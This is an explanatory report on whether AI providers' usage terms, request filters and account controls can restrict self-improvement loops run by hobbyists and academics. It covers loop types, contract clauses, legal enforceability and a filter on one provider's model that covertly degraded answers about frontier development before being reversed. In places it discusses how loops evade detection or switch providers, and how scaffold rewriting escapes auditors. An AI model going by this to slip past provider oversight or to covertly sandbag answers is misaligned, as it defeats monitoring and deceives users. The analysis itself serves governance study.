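# Can AI providers' usage policies restrict hobbyist and academic self-improvement loops?

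## Self-improvement loops and the provider's place in them

A self-improvement loop is a program in which a language model proposes changes to an AI system, tests them, keeps the ones that score better and repeats the process. The idea is decades old and predates the means to build one, but many researchers now work on it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers. In the systematic core of its sample, the number of papers rose from single digits per quarter in early 2024 to roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026.

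Hobbyists and academics can build such loops without owning the language model at the centre. A language model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and whoever holds the weights decides who may run it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, so these are called closed models. Outsiders use them through an API, an interface that takes a request from the user's program and returns the model's answer. The provider charges by the token, a fragment of text often as long as a short word. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Users can run it on hardware they own or rent (self-hosting), or pay a hosted open-weight service, a company that runs such models and sells access through its own API.

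A company that rents out a closed model therefore has some power to interrupt other people's experiments that rely on it. The extent of that power depends on the kind of loop and on what alternatives the user has.

### Why restrict loops at all

Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, explains for general readers the fear that an AI system that keeps optimising its own code and training might improve so fast that it passes human abilities and escapes human control. Safety researchers sometimes call this an intelligence explosion. Anthropic gave a more modest version of this reason in June 2026, when it announced a filter that would make its model Claude Fable 5 less useful for frontier model development. In a passage that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduces, the company said that recent models can accelerate their own development. It soon walked back the policy.

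Providers also have a separate safety argument against copying. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that a model trained illicitly on Claude's answers is unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks.

A provider can also have a commercial reason to keep the best loops in-house, whatever it believes about safety. Willison transcribes a video that Anthropic made for investors in November 2026, ahead of its stock-market listing. In it, the company describes its "compute multipliers", discoveries that let the same hardware train a better model, as an advantage that rivals will find hard to replicate, and it predicts that Claude will eventually find them entirely by itself. A commercial motive doesn't show that the safety argument is insincere, but it does mean that a restriction on outsiders, taken alone, is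 poor evidence of either motive.

Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher whom Willison quotes, turned the safety argument around. If the lab with the best model wants to slow things down, he wrote, it should bar itself from using that model for frontier research and leave everyone else free to use it. The reverse policy lets the frontier advance and widens the imbalance of power. (Howard himself wants no slowdown; his complaint is that the policy does not fit its stated purpose.)

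Another objection concerns scale. According to Chen and colleagues, nearly all the work they surveyed improves a system against a fixed, external standard while a human audits the results. They think the safety risks come mainly from systems that also rewrite their own standard of success. A graduate student who tunes a coding agent overnight is far from building such a system, so a provider that restricts the student needs a further argument about what such work leads to.

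### How a loop runs

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) represents an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold (the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model). The scaffold turns the model into an agent by letting it open files, run programs, read the results and try again, rather than stop after answering one request.

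A loop begins with a starting version of the system and a way of scoring it. A program gives a language model the current version, usually with a record of where it failed, and prompts it for a change. The program then applies the change, runs the new version on test problems and compares the scores. If the new version does better, it becomes the starting point for the next round. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a nearly identical process in the Self-Taught Optimizer, where the improver receives its own program and a scoring function, queries a language model for several candidate versions, and returns the one with the highest score.

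A self-improvement loop depends on how its results are scored. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement so that "better" has meaning only relative to some evaluator, whether a test suite, a proof checker or another model acting as judge. The scoring often happens on the user's own computer, as does the decision to keep or discard each idea, so the provider may supply the ideas without ever learning which of them worked.

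A loop in this sense has to change the system and carry the change forward. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) likewise says that a coding agent evolves only if it retains an update and reuses it in later work. A model that drafts an answer, criticises the draft and writes a second one has improved the answer, but the model itself is unchanged when it starts the next task. Chen and colleagues use "self-improvement" more broadly to include such revision. The narrower sense is more useful here because hardly anyone proposes to stop people from asking a model to check its work.

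### Four kinds of loop

**Scaffold loops (kind A).** An agent rewrites its own scaffold (Σ) while the weights (θ) stay fixed. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built on rented closed models, that keeps an archive of coding agents. The system picks a parent from the archive, favoring high scorers with few offspring. The parent analyzes the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the resulting agent, archives it if it runs and can still edit code, and picks another parent. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes a similar system.

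Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that an agent can improve itself even when its weights are fixed. An agent that writes itself a better testing tool can then make and check repairs it could not before, without any retraining. An auditor who looks only for changes to the model would miss this improvement. The three authors present the claim as a hypothesis and specify the experiment that would test it, but they did not run it.

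**Training-code loops (kind B).** An agent edits the code that trains a small model. The best-known example is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026). The agent may edit only one file, which holds the small model's design and training procedure. After each five-minute training run, the program measures how well the new model predicts text it has not seen, and the agent keeps or discards the edit. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight, on one graphics processor. Karpathy tells users to start up "your Claude/Codex or whatever you want" as the agent.

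Kahn notes that this falls short of the science-fiction scenario, because the agent improves a different and much less sophisticated model rather than itself. But Karpathy expects every frontier lab to run the same procedure at scale, with swarms of agents tuning small models and applying the best ideas to larger ones. That expectation is why a loop on one graphics processor gets attention in a debate about intelligence explosions.

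**Distillation loops (kind C).** Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method" but objects to competitors using it to copy Claude without permission. Distillation becomes a loop only when the user tests the student, finds its weaknesses, and gets more examples from the stronger model to address them.

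**Self-training loops (kind D).** A model learns from its own outputs. In each round of *G-Zero* (2026), one model learns to write hard questions with helpful hints, and a second model answers each question with and without the hint. Training then pushes the second model towards the answers it gave with the hint, and the improved model enters the next round. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) reports gains from a similar method with no outside training data. When answers can't be checked, though, the quality of the reward model that grades them limits how far the method can go.

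Self-training differs from the other three because it changes θ, the weights of the model that produced the data. An API returns text, not weights, so a user who collects a closed model's answers can use them only to train a different model, which is distillation. The only way to train the closed model itself is through the provider's fine-tuning service, if it has one. The user uploads examples, the provider trains a version of the model on them, and the user pays to use the result.

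OpenAI is ending fine-tuning of its own models in stages, which are listed on its *Deprecations* page. On May 7, 2026, the company stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On July 2, it stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. From January 6, 2027, the remaining active customers cannot start new jobs either. Even before the closure, the service covered only GPT-4.1 variants and o4-mini, if a user's post in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* is right. Anyone who wants to run a self-training loop without asking a provider's permission needs a model with open weights.

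A self-improvement loop can combine these kinds. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that updates both the scaffold and the weights, and such a system needs whatever its most demanding part needs.

### What the provider supplies and what it can see

| Loop | What changes | What it needs from a closed provider | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Scaffold | Prompts, tools and code around a fixed model | Ordinary API access, for both the edits and the tests | Most of the loop: the proposed edits and the model's work on each test problem |
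| B. Training code | The program that trains a small model | Ordinary API access, for the edits | The training code and any results the agent reads; the training itself runs on the user's hardware |
| C. Distillation | The weights of another model | A large number of answers | The questions and the answers, but not the student model |
| D. Self-training | The weights of the model that produced the data | A fine-tuning service, or nothing if the model is open-weight | Training files and jobs on its own service; nothing if the user trains an open-weight model elsewhere |

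The last column describes what passes through the provider's systems, not what the provider keeps or examines. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and these logs may include prompts and responses. Customers approved for "zero data retention" can keep their content out of the logs, though fine-tuning jobs do not qualify. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the existing safety systems evaluate these customers' interactions one at a time, but some serious risks become visible only across several. The company has therefore developed automated checks that examine related requests together without showing the content to its staff.

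A loop is visible only across several requests. Someone who asks a model to speed up a training script might be running the hundredth round of a loop or doing homework. Anthropic makes the same point about distillation. A prompt that asks for expert data analysis looks harmless, and the pattern emerges when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A hobbyist's hundred experiments a night don't produce that much traffic. Some loops are also split across sessions. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes experiments on Claude Opus 5 in which every iteration opens a fresh session and the only memory is the user's code repository. The provider would have to link those sessions to recognise the loop.

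Providers have four instruments for acting on what they see:

- **Terms** are the provider's contract with the user, including its usage policy. A clause stops no request, but it gives the provider grounds to refuse service.
- **Request filters** are automated classifiers that block a request, or pass it to a weaker model, because of its content.
- **Identity checks**, also known as know-your-customer or KYC checks, verify who holds an account. They make it harder for a banned user to return under a new name. Anthropic says that it has strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the pathways that fraudsters most often exploited, and the educational accounts at least are a natural way in for academics.
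- **Rate limits** cap requests, tokens or spending in a given period. They slow any heavy user, whatever the purpose.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that companies which rent out computing power could serve regulators as record keepers, verifiers and enforcers, among other roles. An API provider that keeps logs, checks identities and can ban users can play a similar part. Whether this achieves anything depends on how much of the traffic from self-improvement loops has to go through its API.

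### When a provider is a chokepoint

The word "chokepoint" comes from geography. Wilson Center's *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* begins with narrow passages such as the Strait of Hormuz and extends the idea to modern concentrations of production and infrastructure. A provider is a chokepoint for self-improvement loops if three conditions hold:

1. The loops must pass through the provider.
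2. The provider can see them there and stop them.
3. There is no cheap route around.

AI chips come fairly close to meeting these conditions. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bases its case for governing chips on four properties: large installations can be detected, the hardware can be counted, it can be withheld from buyers, and its supply chain is highly concentrated. An API provider has one advantage over a chip regulator, because it receives the content of every request, whereas finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it. The provider is weaker on the third condition, because users can download substitutes for its model.

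A simple formula turns the three conditions into a number:

**share of loops stopped = p × d × (1 − s)**

Here p is the share of loops that use closed models, d is the share of those that the provider identifies and blocks, and s is the share of the blocked loops that continue elsewhere, whether with another closed provider, on a hosted open-weight service or on the user's own machine. Each share applies only to the loops left from the step before, so the formula holds even if the three are not independent.

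Suppose, purely for illustration, that p = 0.8, d = 0.5 and s = 0.7. Of 100 loops, 80 use closed models, and the provider blocks 40 of them. Of those, 28 carry on elsewhere and 12 stop, so the policy stops 12% of all loops. If the provider doubled its detection rate and caught every loop on its service, that figure would rise only to 24%, because most of the blocked users would still have somewhere to go. Halving s to 0.35 while leaving detection at one half would raise it slightly more, to 26%. On these numbers, blocked users' ability to switch matters at least as much as the provider's ability to detect them.

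The right values surely differ by kind of loop. For self-training, p will be close to zero once fine-tuning services close. For scaffold loops it may be high, since the agent's quality depends directly on the model. The formula also ignores users whom a filter blocks by mistake, people who read the terms and never start, and loops that continue on the same service at a slower pace.

It also wrongly assumes that a loop loses nothing when it moves to another model. A second measure is therefore needed to show how much capability users lose by moving. One can run the same loop on the closed model and on its replacement and compare the gains. If a loop adds 20 points to a test score on the closed model and 15 on an open-weight one (invented numbers again), a user who moves loses a quarter of the improvement.

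There is some reason to expect such a loss in scaffold loops. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that a model's fixed weights limit how capable an agent can become, however its scaffold is rewritten. On that assumption, a user who moves to a weaker model may lower that limit as well as the agent's starting point. They also cite a study in which a model designed its own improvement process as it ran. This method beat more conventional pipelines when the model was strong but lost to them when it was of medium strength. If that result generalises, a provider that cannot stop a loop may still be able to make it considerably less productive, provided the open-weight alternatives are weak enough.

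## What the terms forbid and whether they can be enforced

Of the provider's four instruments, the contract takes the least effort to use, since a single clause applies to every customer. The lists of prohibited uses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict competition, training on outputs, automated access and resale. They do not mention self-improvement, but a self-improvement loop can violate any of these restrictions.

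### Bans on competing models and bans on any model

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January 1, forbid individual ChatGPT users from using output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI", and its *Europe Terms of Use* repeat the ban. The separate contract for API customers, OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, has the same prohibition "except for a Permitted Exception" in a copy from June 2025. OpenAI's older, undated *Business Terms* give an idea of what such exceptions cover. Customers could use output to build models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as they did not distribute or sell those models, and they could fine-tune the models that OpenAI itself offered.

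Anthropic restricts AI training in three documents, each with a different rule. Its Commercial Terms, which govern the API, date from June 17, 2025, according to the contract tracker ConductAtlas. As reproduced there, they forbid customers to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic approves. Private subscribers accept the *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since October 8, 2025, which forbid them to develop competing products or services, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". The *Usage Policy* applies to both groups and forbids using outputs to "train an AI model" without Anthropic's authorization.

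The difference between "competing" and "any" matters to hobbyists. Suppose a student asks Claude to help improve a small model that identifies birds from recordings. That model doesn't compete with Claude, so the commercial terms don't forbid an API customer from doing this. A subscriber doing the same breaks the consumer terms if "any" has its ordinary meaning. But because of the word "including", one can also read the clause as covering only competing models. Courts commonly read an ambiguous standard-form clause against the company that drafted it, which would favor the student.

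Anthropic interprets its terms in a help article, *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* Customers may train classifiers, summarisers, search tools and other models that do not compete with Claude, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended text generation. However, the article also bans using the service to train or develop AI models without written permission, and it lists "using Outputs as training targets" among the forbidden uses. Someone who trains a sentiment classifier on labels that Claude wrote is using outputs as training targets, so the article both permits and forbids the project.

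Anthropic released its current usage policy on October 8, 2026, effective November 12, according to Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*. The policy addresses model development only in its clause on training, which is not among the changes that the press highlighted. In June Anthropic had tried a filter against frontier model development, but the new policy contains no matching prohibition. Anthropic can still refuse such requests, because the policy treats real-time safeguards as separate from the rules. A user whose request is blocked has therefore not necessarily violated the policy.

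Google's Gemini API terms bar developers from building competing models. Its general terms, which apply to everybody else, are broader. The May 2024 version treats it as abuse to use AI-generated content from Google's services to develop machine-learning models "or related AI technology". xAI bars consumers from building competing models or services, and its enterprise clause also covers products that are merely similar to its own.

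*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on Mistral and DeepSeek. It compares the terms of six consumer services as of November 6, 2025. Mistral, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all forbade consumers to train models on outputs. Only DeepSeek let its users use outputs for any purpose, including training models.

All these clauses share two ambiguities. One is whether they cover only training a model on another model's output, or also using that output to develop a model in other ways. In a training-code loop such as Karpathy's *autoresearch*, the closed model writes code, but none of its output becomes training data. Anthropic's usage policy gives "model scraping" and "model distillation" as examples, which suggests that the company had training data in mind. OpenAI's terms use the verb "develop", which plausibly covers code.

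The word "compete" is also ambiguous. If it means competing in the market, a model that trains for five minutes on one graphics processor does not compete with any provider. But Anthropic's help article defines competition by the kind of model, and under that reading Karpathy's small text predictor is a forbidden kind, regardless of its quality.

Anthropic gives both safety and commercial reasons for the restriction. It objects that a model trained on Claude's answers loses Claude's safeguards, and that it cannot monitor how people use such a model. It also objects that customers who build a rival this way are using Anthropic's investment against it. Both kinds of reason are sensible, but a test based on competition serves the commercial purpose much better than the safety one. It would forbid a harmless chatbot but permit a self-improvement loop that produced a dangerous specialist model,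 as long as no provider sold a competing product.

### Automated access and resale

Consumer terms also restrict how a user reaches the model, whatever the purpose. OpenAI forbids individual users to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" and to circumvent rate limits. Anthropic forbids subscribers to use bots or scripts unless they connect with an API key or have explicit permission. A user whose script sends a hundred prompts a night through a chat subscription therefore breaks the rules, even if the script only improves a recipe collection.

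This is harder to apply to coding agents. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are built to work through long tasks on their own, so a user who leaves one running overnight is presumably using it as the company intended. The case is less certain if the user's own script restarts the agent for every round. Using an API key removes most of the difficulty, because APIs are meant to be called by programs. OpenAI's older business terms, for instance, allowed customers to extract data only "as permitted through the APIs".

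Anthropic's new policy covers resale in more detail than its contracts do. It forbids users to resell or proxy Claude through unauthorized means, including services that "route requests through consumer subscriptions" or misrepresent which program is making the request. The Russian news item *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026) describes this as one of two additions aimed at abuses in the sale of access; the other concerns stolen data and fake payment details. The resale clause matters to loops because a subscription can be a cheaper source of tokens than the API, and some hobbyists would like to use one with their own scaffold. OpenAI's older business terms also prohibit buying, selling or transferring API keys.

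### The clauses applied to the four kinds of loop

The table covers each clause separately, so a loop is safe only if it complies with every clause in the contract its user accepted. The table includes self-training only through a closed provider's own fine-tuning service, the only form such a provider can offer.

| Clause | A. Scaffold | B. Training code | C. Distillation | D. Self-training by fine-tuning service |
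|---|---|---|---|---|
| No competing models (OpenAI; Google's API terms) | Allowed | Unclear; allowed if the small model does not compete | Forbidden if the student competes | Allowed at OpenAI, while the service lasts |
| No competing products or services (Anthropic's commercial terms; xAI) | Unclear if the user releases the agent | Unclear; allowed if the small model does not compete | Forbidden if the student competes | Allowed at Anthropic |
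| No development of any model (Anthropic's consumer terms; Google's general terms) | Unclear | Forbidden on a literal reading | Forbidden | Does not arise |
| No training on outputs (Anthropic's usage policy; Mistral's consumer terms) | Allowed | Unclear; probably allowed | Forbidden | Allowed at Anthropic |
| No automated access (OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms) | Forbidden for unapproved scripts | Forbidden for unapproved scripts | Forbidden for unapproved scripts | Does not arise |
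| No resale or proxying (Anthropic's usage policy) | Allowed on the user's own account | Allowed on the user's own account | Allowed on the user's own account | Allowed on the user's own account |
| DeepSeek's consumer terms | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Does not arise |

The terms restrict scaffold loops least, because a scaffold is not a model. Anthropic's commercial clause could still apply, since it covers any competing "product or service" and Anthropic sells a coding agent. Someone who lets Claude improve a coding agent overnight and then publishes the result has arguably built a competitor to Claude Code. The same project on OpenAI's API would not involve developing a model.

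The terms restrict distillation more than any other practice, and their clauses on it mostly agree. However, OpenAI's restriction depends on the student model's purpose, while Anthropic's usage policy prohibits distillation even for harmless student models unless the company authorizes it.

Self-training on a provider's own service would fall under the ban on training without an exemption. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* include one, under which fine-tuning does not breach the ban if the customer trains solely within Anthropic's fine-tuning services. Training an open-weight model on its own outputs involves no contract with a closed provider, so a closed provider's ban does not apply.

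### What researchers found when they compared the terms

Pandit and colleagues examined the terms from the perspective of a consumer in the European Union. They applied a codebook of 59 questions to 21 documents from Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and ChatGPT. Two people annotated each service, and a colleague with experience of legal texts settled their differences. The two annotators' answers differed in 86 places, roughly a quarter of the total, mostly where one reported something that the other did not. If researchers who read the terms closely miss this much, a hobbyist who clicks "accept" is unlikely to know what they have agreed to.

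Pandit and colleagues object to the training ban mainly because it is lopsided. All six providers make the user solely responsible for outputs, but five of them forbid the user to train on those outputs. The ban applies equally to paying and non-paying customers and to commercial and hobby use. They accept that a company may want to stop rival developers from copying its model, but they consider it unfair to restrict uses that do the provider no economic harm. They also found that no service explained which violations lead to suspension and which to termination.

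Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, studied the same problem from the researcher's side. In November 2025 they collected the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, listed Anthropic's clauses as a baseline, and compared the other four providers' terms with them. Anthropic's list of restrictions was the longest, followed by OpenAI's. Google's restrictions were broad and vague, and spread over so many documents that it was hard to tell which documents applied.

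The gray areas that Davidson and colleagues identify lie mostly outside AI development. For example, Anthropic restricts emotion recognition, which could rule out ordinary research on sentiment, and bans on bypassing guardrails hinder independent safety tests. None of the 15 categories in their overview is devoted to building or training models. They relied only on the policy documents, and they acknowledge that their account of the effects on research still needs to be checked by interviewing researchers. Many academics may simply ignore the terms.

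As a remedy, they propose a standard "Research Use" addendum, modelled on existing academic licences for commercial software and datasets. It would permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, subject to ethical oversight. In an earlier proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts for the research. The promise not to suspend accounts matters more to someone whose experiment depends on an API.

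Neither proposal fits self-improvement loops perfectly. Longpre and colleagues wanted to protect people who test a provider's model for flaws, but someone running a loop is usually using the model to build something else. A broad research addendum could cover an academic's loop, but a hobbyist has no ethics board to approve a loop. The providers' own exceptions are even narrower. Anthropic lets users apply for adjusted safeguards in certain fields, but it names only two programs, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

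### Would a court enforce the terms?

The legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley think much of this contractual language is weaker than it looks. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), they observed that people break such terms all the time, and that model developers had suspended some accounts but none had sought damages or a court order. They suspected the companies had good reason to hold back. Their argument is mainly about American law, and some parts of it are stronger than others.

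**Formation.** A contract requires agreement, and American courts generally hold users to terms they accepted by clicking a button beside a clear notice. Courts are much less willing to enforce terms behind a link that nobody had to open. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a federal appeals court refused to bind a customer to terms presented that way. Subscriptions and API access both require an account, so the provider can usually show that someone who runs a loop through either one agreed to some terms. Lack of agreement is therefore not the strongest ground for challenging them.

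**Copyright in outputs.** A provider probably doesn't own the copyright in its model's answers, because American copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this requirement in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and the US Copyright Office concluded the same year that a prompt alone does not usually make the user an author either. If the provider did own the copyright, it could sue anyone who copied the answers, including people who never agreed to its terms.

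The providers also assign to users any rights they may have in the output. OpenAI assigns all its "right, title, and interest, if any". Anthropic does the same, but only if the user complies with its terms. A subscriber who distils Claude might therefore never acquire Anthropic's rights in the answers, though this matters only if Anthropic had such rights in the first place.

**Pre-emption.** Federal copyright law displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. The rule is meant to stop people from using state law to restrict the use of material that Congress left free to copy. A ban on training with uncopyrightable text looks like such a restriction, but courts disagree about whether a contract can impose one.

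In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a customer bought a telephone directory on disc and put the listings online, despite a licence that forbade commercial use. The Seventh Circuit assumed that copyright did not protect the listings but still enforced the licence, reasoning that a contract binds only those who accept it. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the song lyrics website Genius complained that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service, but the Second Circuit held that copyright law pre-empted the claim. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed claims against a company that had scraped public posts, partly on the ground that X was trying to set up a private copyright system.

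The last case is the closest geographically, since OpenAI chooses California law and San Francisco courts. A provider could still argue that its situation is different. X was trying to control posts that other people had written, whereas OpenAI sells a service and sets conditions on its use. A promise not to use the service to build a competitor is not obviously a rule about copying.

That defence raises another difficulty, because California voids many contracts that restrain people from a lawful business. Since 2020, though, its courts have judged restraints between businesses by their effect on competition. Henderson and Lemley expect clauses against competition to be harder to enforce than clauses against harmful use. If they are right, the clauses that matter most to self-improvement loops are among the least likely to be enforceable.

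A provider that wins a contract claim normally receives damages for the money it lost through the breach, and must prove the amount with reasonable certainty. A hobbyist's loop causes almost no measurable loss, and the hobbyist has paid for the tokens. The older OpenAI business text also limits each side's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, so a customer who spent $300 in that period would owe at most $300. The cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so it would protect someone who misread an ambiguous clause but not someone who knowingly distilled the provider's model into a rival one.

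A court order may be more useful to a provider than money. OpenAI's terms send most disputes to arbitration but let the company ask a court for an injunction against "unauthorized use or abuse" of its services. An injunction is a serious threat to a company with offices and bank accounts, but it makes little sense against a student with a graphics card.

**Third parties.** Suppose a user publishes 50,000 answers from a closed model, and a stranger downloads them to train a model. Under Anthropic's commercial clause, the user may be liable for supporting someone else's attempt to train a competing model, but the clause does not bind the stranger, who never agreed to it. The provider could sue the stranger for inducing the breach if it could show that the stranger knew about the contract and encouraged the user to break it, but someone who merely finds the answers has done neither.

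The Apache Software Foundation (2026), which oversees many open-source projects, reached a compatible conclusion when it examined whether programmers could contribute AI-written code to its projects. In a draft dated August 2026, its reviewers found nothing in the public terms for Claude, ChatGPT or the Gemini API that would restrict later recipients of ordinary output. Answers that Gemini grounds in Google Search are an exception. Google forbids training on them, and its cloud terms extend the ban to third parties, though it is unclear whether Google could enforce it against people who never agreed to those terms.

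EU consumer law is a separate obstacle to enforcing these terms. A standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Pandit and colleagues argue that current AI terms are potentially unfair under this test, and they give a ban on harmless hobby training as one example. A court would have to apply the test to the particular clause. The protection would help hobbyists more than academics, since a researcher who uses a model for work is probably not acting as a consumer.

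Henderson and Lemley do not see this as a gap that needs filling, because they think private bans of this kind discourage research, restrict competition and create something like copyright where the law deliberately provides none. They would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI are harmful. Until legislators act, however, a developer with a real safety concern has fewer legal tools.

### Why providers close accounts instead

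A provider can avoid nearly all of these problems by closing the user's account. It can do this without owning a copyright, proving a loss or finding the user's address, and the contracts give it wide discretion. Anthropic may act on suspicion of a violation alone, and its options include warning the user and throttling, limiting, suspending or terminating access. Its consumer terms also let it withdraw access "at any time without notice". OpenAI can suspend an individual user whose activity "could cause risk or harm" to the company or anyone else, even if the user broke no specific rule.

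Business customers have somewhat more protection than individual users. Under OpenAI's older text, either side could terminate for a material breach only if the other had failed to fix it within thirty days. The company could suspend access sooner to prevent a credible risk of harm, or for repeated or material policy violations, and it promised reasonable efforts to warn the customer first. Individual users can appeal, but it is up to them to challenge the decision, and their loop stays off in the meantime.

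The unclear wording therefore matters less than a lawyer might expect, because a provider can decide for itself whether *autoresearch* counts as developing a competing model and act without waiting for a court to rule. This discretion also makes the limits hard for cautious users to judge. They have no court rulings to learn from and may avoid work that the provider would have tolerated.

A provider can close the right account only if it can see what the account is doing, which depends partly on where the user bought access. When customers use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the technology that Anthropic supplies does not ordinarily let it see their inputs and outputs. Users have less privacy if they run a loop on what Anthropic calls "Covered Models", because Anthropic reserves the right to keep and review data about the use of these models for safety. This right extends to data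 from the cloud platforms and overrides any promise of zero data retention.

After a provider closes an account, the user still has the improved scaffold, the training code and any saved answers. To recover or suppress them, the provider would have to go to court and face the difficulties just described.

### What the licences of open-weight models restrict

Open-weight models come with licences rather than accounts. The Apache Software Foundation's draft, whose reviewers asked about the status of generated code rather than about loops, lists many models with standard open-source licences. DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 use the MIT licence, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Mistral's Devstral Small 2 use Apache 2.0. Both licences let people use, modify and redistribute the models for any purpose, as long as they preserve the required notices. Neither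 prohibits building competing models, training on outputs or automated use, so both allow all four kinds of loop.

OpenAI and Google are odd entries on that list because each forbids customers to use its rented models to develop a competitor, yet gives away a weaker model that anyone may use for that purpose.

Some of the largest open-weight models have custom licences, but their conditions mostly concern big businesses:

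| Model | Main restriction | Effect on a hobbyist's or academic's loop |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 series (Moonshot) | Very large commercial products must display the model's name | None |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement above a revenue threshold | None in ordinary use |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T (Alibaba) | Sellers of model access or coding assistants need a licence above $50 million in yearly revenue | None in ordinary use |
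| Devstral 2 (Mistral) | No rights if the user's company or employer has global revenue above $20 million a month | May exclude staff of large universities |
| Codestral 22B (Mistral) | Testing, research, personal use and evaluation only | Allowed, but not for production |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B (Alibaba) | Non-commercial research or evaluation only | Allowed for research; a released model trained on its outputs must credit Qwen |

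Devstral 2's revenue limit could exclude academics as well as corporations, because the licence refers to the user's "employer" and many universities take in more than $240 million a year. A professor at such a university might have no right to run the model, while a hobbyist with a small employer or none would be free to use it. Devstral Small, from the same company, has no such limit, so the professor could easily use that instead.

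Meta's Llama licences are the main example of terms that mention improving other models. Llama 2's licence forbade using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model, which would have ruled out most distillation loops. Since Llama 3.1, Meta has allowed such training, but anyone who distributes the resulting model must start its name with "Llama", a rule that hardly affects a private loop. The Apache Software Foundation puts Llama 2 and Llama 4 in one row, which hides this change.

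The old Llama 2 clause would also have been hard to enforce. Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects model weights, since an automatic process produces them, and a licence has little force without an underlying right to license. Even if a court disagreed, Meta would have no usage logs to check for breaches and no account to close, because a downloaded model runs without contacting its developer.

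A company that hosts an open-weight model has its own terms and can close a user's account, whatever the model's licence allows. The licence still matters, too. The Apache Software Foundation's reviewers found that, for models on Hugging Face's hosted service, the platform's terms did not settle what users may do with the output, and they tell programmers to check the model's licence.

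## How Claude Fable 5 filtered requests about AI development

The people most determined to build a competing model are the least likely to obey a ban on building one. In June 2026 Anthropic tried to enforce its own ban with a request filter. The company gave its reasons, changed the filter within two days of the launch, and later documented how the new version works, so the case shows in unusual detail what a provider can do about AI research on its own service.

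### From a hidden limit to a visible one

On June 9, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners. Fable 5, which has the same weights but extra safeguards, went to the general public. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, quotes the launch announcement in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The announcement described classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer it and the user would see a notice.

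A fourth safeguard was missing from that list. It appeared on page 13 of the system card, the 319-page technical report that accompanied the release. Anthropic would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", where LLM stands for large language model. The company gave three examples:

- pretraining pipelines, the software for the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text
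- distributed training infrastructure, which splits that work across many chips
- the design of machine-learning accelerators, the chips themselves

Anthropic did not intend to tell users when it weakened an answer. In the passage that Willison reproduces, the company said it could alter the prompt, apply steering vectors (numbers that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or fine-tune a small part of the weights. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

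Criticism began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that it came from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. The company reversed itself late on June 10, and a spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and API users would receive a reason for each refusal.

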